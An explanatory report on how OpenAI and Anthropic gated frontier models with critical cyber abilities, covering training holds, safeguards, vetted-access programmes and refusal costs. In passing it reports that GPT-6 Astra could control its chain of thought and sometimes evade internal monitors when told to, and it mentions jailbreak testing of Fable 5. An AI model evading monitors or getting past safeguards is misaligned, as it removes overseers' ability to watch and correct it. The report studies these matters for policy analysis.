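OpenAI described the security changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. After the finding of 7 August, it applied its strictest requirements to all work involving Astra or cyber models. These included stronger isolation for model-written code and networks designed so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems.

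OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Its monitoring had previously focused on the riskiest training runs and internal uses. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Staff could still use Astra, but OpenAI expanded their access gradually too. OpenAI required the model to pass a set of alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before making it broadly available inside the company as a coding agent.

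It is difficult to say how much of the delay came from the capability finding. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause on non-compliant Astra work followed the finding. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the late release to both, saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. According to OpenAI's written account, however, some training and testing continued. The threshold alone might have led to a shorter hold, or one that interfered less with training.

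### What the hold cost

Monitoring is the only burden with a figure attached, at roughly 20% extra computing. The percentage is relative to the inference being monitored (running a model to produce output), so a job that needs 100 units of computing needs about 20 more for its monitors. The figure varies a lot between jobs, and it does not mean that OpenAI used a fifth of all its computing for safety.

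This cost continued after the hold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added similar monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much it cost. The spokesperson said the release was late by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI had not announced a release date before the hold, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay was.

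The safeguards also affected customers. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and then slow, pause or stop it. This could happen even to tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially long ones. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would simply stop. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long term.

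Defenders lost the most useful part of the model, at least temporarily. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI decides when to relax the limits and had a commercial reason to do so soon, though this does not make the limits less genuine. According to Forlini, the company regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

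### Who could use Astra, and for what

The first users on 3 September were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI therefore planned to go from a complete hold to general availability within days for most uses, and the hold continued only for advanced cyber work.

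A small group of "alpha testers" received that part of the model first. A spokesperson described them as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI did not announce a date or a measurable test for that step.

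Users outside the trusted-access programme cannot use Astra to run large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or to chain several exploits into one attack. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With the Daybreak Blue setting, it completed 92%. Even Daybreak Blue blocks most of the riskiest work, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks.

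The accounts of what the first users received do not fully match. Forlini reports that the alpha testers had full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. In the system card, OpenAI describes starting Daybreak with a limited set of organisations and "full production cyber safeguards", with more permissive settings to come. They may be describing different groups. If they are describing the same group, the testers had less freedom than the press briefing suggested.

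OpenAI widened access in two documented ways before the end of September. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that it rated High rather than Critical, and let eligible Daybreak Blue users use them with fewer cyber refusals. A week later it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers and browsers. Dots gave Astra a more autonomous role in an ordinary product less than four weeks after its release. Neither step gave more people access to Astra's restricted cyber abilities, and the system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no such expansion.

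### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

OpenAI had committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether it complied depends on when it was required to halt and what counts as specifying those safeguards.

On 7 August OpenAI had not formally found that Astra was Critical. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached that level or that it forecasts will, but it requires a halt only for models that have reached it. A partial pause was therefore defensible while the finding was "cannot rule out". By the time OpenAI formally found Astra Critical, it also considered the safeguards sufficient. The halt rule is meant for a model that has been designated Critical and cannot yet be protected, and by its own account OpenAI never had one.

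This shows that a developer could avoid the rule's halt by continuing limited work on a suspected Critical model and confirming the finding only after finishing the safeguards. Nothing indicates that OpenAI timed its decision this way, and it needed some weeks to gather evidence. But the rule would work better if serious doubt about whether a model is Critical were enough to trigger it.

OpenAI had also specified at least some requirements before it restarted the large run. Its August statement described stronger isolation, monitoring and continuous security testing, some of which it had only started to implement. OpenAI later wrote that it restarted the run after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. It published its description of what Critical cyber safeguards must achieve on 1 September, four days after the restart and two days before the release. According to that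 description, the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

OpenAI did not set a measurable level for either of these goals, such as how often a skilled attacker may get past the safeguards. The framework has several pages of example safeguards, tests and required security practices for High models, but no equivalent for Critical ones. It requires OpenAI to specify the standard, but not to publish it. OpenAI probably had an internal list of requirements before 28 August, which may count as a standard. But by the time it released Astra, it had not published a standard general and precise enough for someone else to check a model against. OpenAI did not break a rule by failing to update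 the framework first, because it had only said that it expected to do so.

OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August, which conflicts with a literal reading of "halt further development." OpenAI could reply that it allowed only work that met its new requirements, and that stopping everything would also have stopped the tests needed to build the safeguards. That is a reasonable way to run a hold, but the framework has no exception for it.

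OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation over an earlier model. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, even though the group believed the model had triggered the High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of its framework, which ties the safeguards to large-scale internal use in wording that can be read more than one way. Such disputes now have legal consequences, because a California law in force since January requires major AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

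OpenAI added safeguards against misalignment for Astra and stated that the overall risk was low enough for release under the framework. It has not publicly explained how continued training was consistent with the instruction to halt.

OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient is also open to question. They include monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. Axios reported that the company called the decline in how well the reasoning could be monitored serious. OpenAI released the model anyway because it believed Astra was less likely to misbehave and that other safeguards would help if it did.

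### Who approved the release?

According to the system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not say whether the chief executive or a delegate made that decision, or when.

The card also omits the text of the group's recommendation, so readers cannot tell whether members disagreed or attached conditions. OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report because the full version contains details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold test methods and known weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the people who accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI also does not mention in its account of the approval whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision.

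The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined how easily people could monitor Astra. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. OpenAI went ahead without those results, which were the closest to the danger that its monitoring is supposed to address.

The public knows even less about the decision to resume training. OpenAI gave the restart date and said the new requirements were in place, but did not say who made that judgment or whether the Safety Advisory Group took part. The framework requires the group to review each covered deployment, but does not clearly require its approval before a paused training run restarts. This is a serious gap for a Critical model, which the framework treats as dangerous even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

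## How does access limited to chosen organisations work?

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra from all its customers during its hold. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, declined to sell it to the public, and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The organisations found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with its riskiest abilities blocked, and kept a less restricted version for vetted users.

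### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. Before that, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. The public learnt about Mythos in March from a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally exposed. According to Fortune (2026), the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

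The formal announcement came on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

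Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic tested both models on bugs in Firefox 147, with some of the browser's protections removed. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one bug, and unreliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four. In an outside test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The test showed that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, which is much easier than breaking into a well-defended one.

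Anthropic withheld the model largely because of these abilities, but stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. By then the policy no longer covered cyber operations. Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk as low in the areas the policy did cover. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

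Anthropic deserves some credit for the decision, since it gave up sales that its own rules allowed. But the decision also reveals a gap in those rules, which did not cover a danger that Anthropic's leaders thought serious enough to justify withholding their best model. The rules also lacked criteria for ending such a hold. At launch, Anthropic gave only the general condition that it needed to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk.

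### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. Its outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

The terms limited use to cybersecurity, and Anthropic's general usage policy still applied. Partners could scan their own software and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to expose a system's weaknesses. Before admitting more organisations in June, Anthropic required each one to meet its security standards.

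Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners were to share what they learnt with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published its first results after 45 days.

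### Why monitor trusted defenders without blocking them?

Anthropic monitored the partners with classifiers (automated detectors of risky requests) but did not set the classifiers to block anything. They looked for three kinds of use:

- **Prohibited use**, which is almost never legitimate, such as developing a computer worm.
- **High-risk dual use**, which has some legitimate purposes but could do significant harm, such as developing an exploit.
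- **Dual use**, which is often legitimate but could do harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic planned to block prohibited use and, in most cases, high-risk dual use in public models with strong cyber abilities. The same blocks would have made the model much less useful to Glasswing partners, because a security team may need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and find out how serious it is.

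The wording of a request often doesn't show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. A practitioner writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, gives the example of asking how an attacker would steal login tokens. Someone writing a rule to detect the theft would ask the same question as someone writing the malware. A filter with no information about who is asking has to allow both requests or block both.

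Vetting supplies that information, so if a monitor detects someone building a worm, Anthropic knows which organisation to contact and can cut off its access. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was therefore able to run the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories without the extra safeguards that public models have, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026).

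A monitor that doesn't block may flag misuse only after the user has the answer. A dishonest employee, or an outsider using a partner's account, could therefore obtain a working exploit. Anthropic justified monitoring without blocking by the release's small size and narrow purpose, so the justification weakens as the number of users grows.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A 22 May progress update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed in total.

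Outside testers also found the model unusually capable. It was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's multistage cyberattack simulations. XBOW, a security company, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of attacks on websites. These tests measured how well the model could attack, not whether anyone's software became safer.

The figures for open-source software are more informative. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical, so the model often overestimated how serious a flaw was.

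Anthropic had by then reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. The maintainers had patched 75.

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard covering flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded the May counts of reported and patched flaws, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts.

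| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, pointed out that the 97 patches in the May figures were less than 1% of everything the model had found. By November, maintainers had fixed a larger share of the reported flaws, but the number without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

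Some of those 4,458 are probably false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But even the 629 may overstate the gain, because a patch doesn't protect users who haven't installed it. The November totals also include flaws found by other Claude models, so neither the gain nor the backlog is due to Mythos Preview alone.

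Many flaws had not reached a maintainer. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November. They confirmed 94% of those, but Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws.

VulnCheck, a security company, criticised Anthropic's public ledger of findings for not linking them to standard vulnerability identifiers, which made the claims harder to check. By November Anthropic was publishing identifiers and details for findings whose disclosure period had ended.

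### Why the gain depends on repair

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' head start was limited.

Announcing a flaw also helps attackers exploit it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes in one test to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Anyone who takes weeks to install updates would be vulnerable to an attacker with a similar model.

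Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser and repaired flaws unusually quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers used a single release, Firefox 150, to fix 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

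Mozilla had built much of the system it needed before it tried Mythos Preview. After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February, its engineers built software that let Claude Opus 4.6 search one file at a time and write a test case to prove each bug. They connected this software to the rest of their bug-fixing process, from removing duplicates to shipping the fix, and could then easily swap in the stronger model.

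An attacker usually has to chain several Firefox bugs together to take over someone's computer, and Mozilla rates a bug as high severity without building an exploit to check. These numbers therefore do not mean that Mythos Preview found 180 ways to take over a computer. Mozilla also found serious bugs with public models. But it did fix the bugs it found, which most open-source projects struggled to do.

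Many of those projects rely on volunteers. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster, even with a weaker model. Users of Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of its launch using the publicly available Opus 4.7. Extra staff may therefore help understaffed projects more than exclusive access to the best model would.

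Cloudflare argues in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than how fast anyone patches it. Cloudflare sells products for this purpose, but Mozilla's experience supports the argument. Mythos and other models repeatedly tried and failed to escape Firefox's security sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed off with a design change. Such a change can stop attacks that use flaws nobody has found yet.

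### From a closed circle to a public model

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

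A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected partners to find Mythos 5 at least as capable as Mythos Preview in most cases, so its reason for ending the hold was not that the model had proved less dangerous.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. As evidence that this would work, Anthropic reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of using the model as though it had no safeguards. In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when testers used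 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

Anthropic also began keeping data for 30 days from all use of Mythos-class models, including use by business customers. It wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests, which checking each request separately might miss.

The timing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop them, and seven days later it judged them ready. The final tests may have finished that week, or Anthropic may have been too pessimistic in its earlier posts about work that was nearly done. It had not published a measurable standard, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards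 had improved or the company had become willing to accept more risk. Anthropic did say that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, and that it accepted overly broad blocking in order to do so.

Anthropic did not cite progress on repairs as a reason for the release. Eighteen days earlier, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious open-source flaws reported to them. The public was relying on Fable 5's safeguards to keep attackers from using the model to find and exploit the rest.

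Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US government order. It later restored them, but the less restricted version was still withheld from general release.

### Should a company choose the defenders?

Glasswing gave Anthropic great influence over who could defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over competitors without it. Axios also noted that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI, both then considering going public, make money from their most powerful models while keeping the hacking abilities restricted.

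Smaller firms and independent specialists were less likely to get access. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) complained that Mythos was available only to those "hand-selected by Anthropic" and that new restrictions on Anthropic's public models interrupted legitimate security work. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but those without it still had to deal with the bug reports the model produced.

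Governments were also waiting for Anthropic, a private company, to decide who would have access to Mythos. Mozur and Satariano (2026), in an article listed in the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website, reported that the model had triggered emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies around the world as Anthropic made that decision.

Anthropic's main defence is that the benefits spread far beyond the partners. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including small firms that never use the model. But Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

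This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for favouring one security vendor over another, because part of the benefit then goes to the vendor's business.

Anthropic widened access in two main ways in the months after it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that in August the company let business customers run Mythos 5 scans through Claude Security and began working with security companies to put the model into their products. Users of these products receive a patch or an alert but cannot give the model their own instructions, so they have less opportunity to misuse it. This could help firms too small to join Glasswing, but many would have to buy the help from companies that already had access.

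Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, which TNW (2026) linked to the shortage of people to patch flaws. Recipients can use the credits for automated patching as well as more scanning, but not to pay maintainers' salaries.

In October Anthropic opened a broader application process, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The process has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, each with its own security requirements. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers with a paid plan can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

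Anthropic also published reasons why it might refuse an applicant. It considers whether it can verify the applicant's identity, whether the work is defensive, and whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants now have a much better idea of Anthropic's criteria than when they lobbied it privately, but the company still decides who gets access and can later narrow or withdraw it.

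By November Anthropic was offering *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted users at about a third of Mythos Preview's original price, which made cost less of an obstacle. Approval was still difficult at the highest level, Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review every new organisation in depth. A foreign agency seeking this access therefore has to satisfy both Anthropic and, in practice, the US government.

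## Can a model be released with its dangerous abilities blocked?

A developer can sell a model to everyone while blocking most attempts to use its dangerous abilities, as Anthropic has done with Claude Fable since June 2026. The model still has those abilities, but software tries to recognise and block risky requests. Software strict enough to stop attackers also interrupts some ordinary work, so Anthropic and OpenAI relax it for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Those checks don't help if a criminal takes over an approved account, or if the model does damage that nobody asked for.

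### Refusals, classifiers and rerouting

Capability gating starts with training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. Some people will find wordings that get past this training, so the developer also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI models that inspect both the user's request and the main model's answer. When a classifier detects something risky, it blocks the main model's response, and the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The developer can also search stored conversations for misuse.

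Classifiers run alongside the model, whereas trained refusals are part of it, so a developer can retrain a classifier or switch it off for one customer without changing the model. This lets Anthropic offer the same model as both Fable and Mythos.

Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic included distillation because someone could release the resulting copy without any safeguards. When a classifier passed a request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic told the user. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

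Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's cyber classifiers blocked exploit development, ambiguous requests such as looking for vulnerabilities, and a band of probably innocent requests that Anthropic calls the "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually get answers only to requests in this band. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so many of the model's false refusals were an expected result of the design.

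### Fable and Mythos from version 5 to version 5.2

Anthropic has changed what the public model may do several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the public model |
|---|---|
| 9 June (Fable 5) | Anthropic rerouted cybersecurity requests and almost all biology and chemistry requests |
| 1 July | It added a classifier against a newly reported bypass, which also flagged more routine coding and debugging |
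| 7 August | It narrowed the biology classifier, cutting biology reroutes by about 85% in its tests |
| 1 September (Fable 5.1) | It let users look for software flaws, but not develop exploits for them |
| 9 November (Fable 5.2) | It kept the split between a public and a vetted version |

Anthropic made the biology restrictions so broad at first because it no longer trusted a narrow block on questions about weapons. In one test, Mythos-class models with no specific training for the task outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

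Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should allow, consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The process took several weeks. Anthropic estimated that making the safeguards much more precise before release would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It chose to give most customers the model early and leave biologists with a weaker one.

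In June, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks", but they waited longer than that. After the August update, Fable answered far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but Anthropic still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic had enrolled the programme's first participants by the time of *Made with Fable 5.1*, in September.

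As of version 5.2, Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that want Mythos to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for life sciences. Approval in one area doesn't relax the safeguards in the other. For example, a drug company's scientists can get Mythos with more permissive biology safeguards while the cyber safeguards stay on.

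### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began sorting users by identity in February 2026, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to stop attackers had long hindered legitimate security work. Verified users would face fewer restrictions, but still could not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

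OpenAI added more levels in the spring. In April it offered the most thoroughly verified users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on vulnerability research. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows OpenAI's rules as of late November.

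| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Approved businesses, and a few individuals by exception |
| What OpenAI checks | Nothing beyond the ordinary account | Identity, intended use, risk, and benefit to wider security | The same factors; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and a verified security set-up |
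| What it unlocks | Code review, patching and general defence | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, for work such as malware analysis | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised attacks and vulnerability research |
| What stays forbidden | Cyber abuse, including unauthorised testing | The same, plus passing access to customers or other outsiders | The same as for Blue |

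After approval, an administrator still has to enable the extra permissions for particular staff or projects, and the user then has to turn them on for the request.

OpenAI has not given Blue users the same freedom on its newest models. A Blue user gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's cyber abilities through Blue, but by late November it had done so only for Blue users in Red-approved organisations. Most verified defenders therefore still had ordinary safeguards on the best models.

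The two tiers also remove different layers of protection. When Blue launched, it switched off the outside classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% for Red users. The trained refusals therefore blocked nearly all of the riskiest requests even without the classifiers.

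### One request from three accounts

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different access levels as of May. The user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender might need to check that a repair worked.

A user with an ordinary account sees a warning about possible cyber risk, or the model declines and suggests something safer, such as a tool that checks whether the installed software is affected. For a user with a verified account, the model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

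If the verified user then asks the model to run the attack against a live server at a named address, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help check systems the user owns. For a specially approved account, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and confirms that it works on a local test machine.

The published request contains no evidence that the user has permission to attack the live server. OpenAI forbids unauthorised attacks at every level, but at the highest level the company relies much more on choosing honest users and monitoring what they do.

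### Access for life scientists

For biology, OpenAI instead built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, for approved research organisations. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers in April. Organisations had to be working to improve human health, conducting legitimate research, and maintaining strong security. At first only US organisations qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

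GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery, which uses an older model, as suited to everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier gives a limited set of organisations the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research for frontier biology, after an additional review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, apparently because it has checked them less thoroughly beforehand. Neither tier lets an organisation offer the model to its own customers.

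OpenAI also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers working on defences against biological threats, including early detection of outbreaks (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology apply through another scheme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. The applicant must also have controls against misuse by its own staff, including a named person responsible for watching for it. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. These duties address the risk of a dishonest scientist at a respectable laboratory, which checking an organisation's name and address would miss.

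### What gating costs legitimate users

Most customers rarely ask about security or biology, so specialists in those fields could be interrupted constantly without raising Fable's 5% average much. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. AI researchers also objected to the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

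Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Security researchers also complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist model that completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's advanced test.

These complaints are anecdotes, but Anthropic has published one useful measurement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably explain the 5.1-point gap. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes the points as lost on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic reported a gap of only 0.7 points for version 5.2 on a test of scientific research. Because the two tests contain different work, the smaller gap does not establish that the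 safeguards now reduce performance less.

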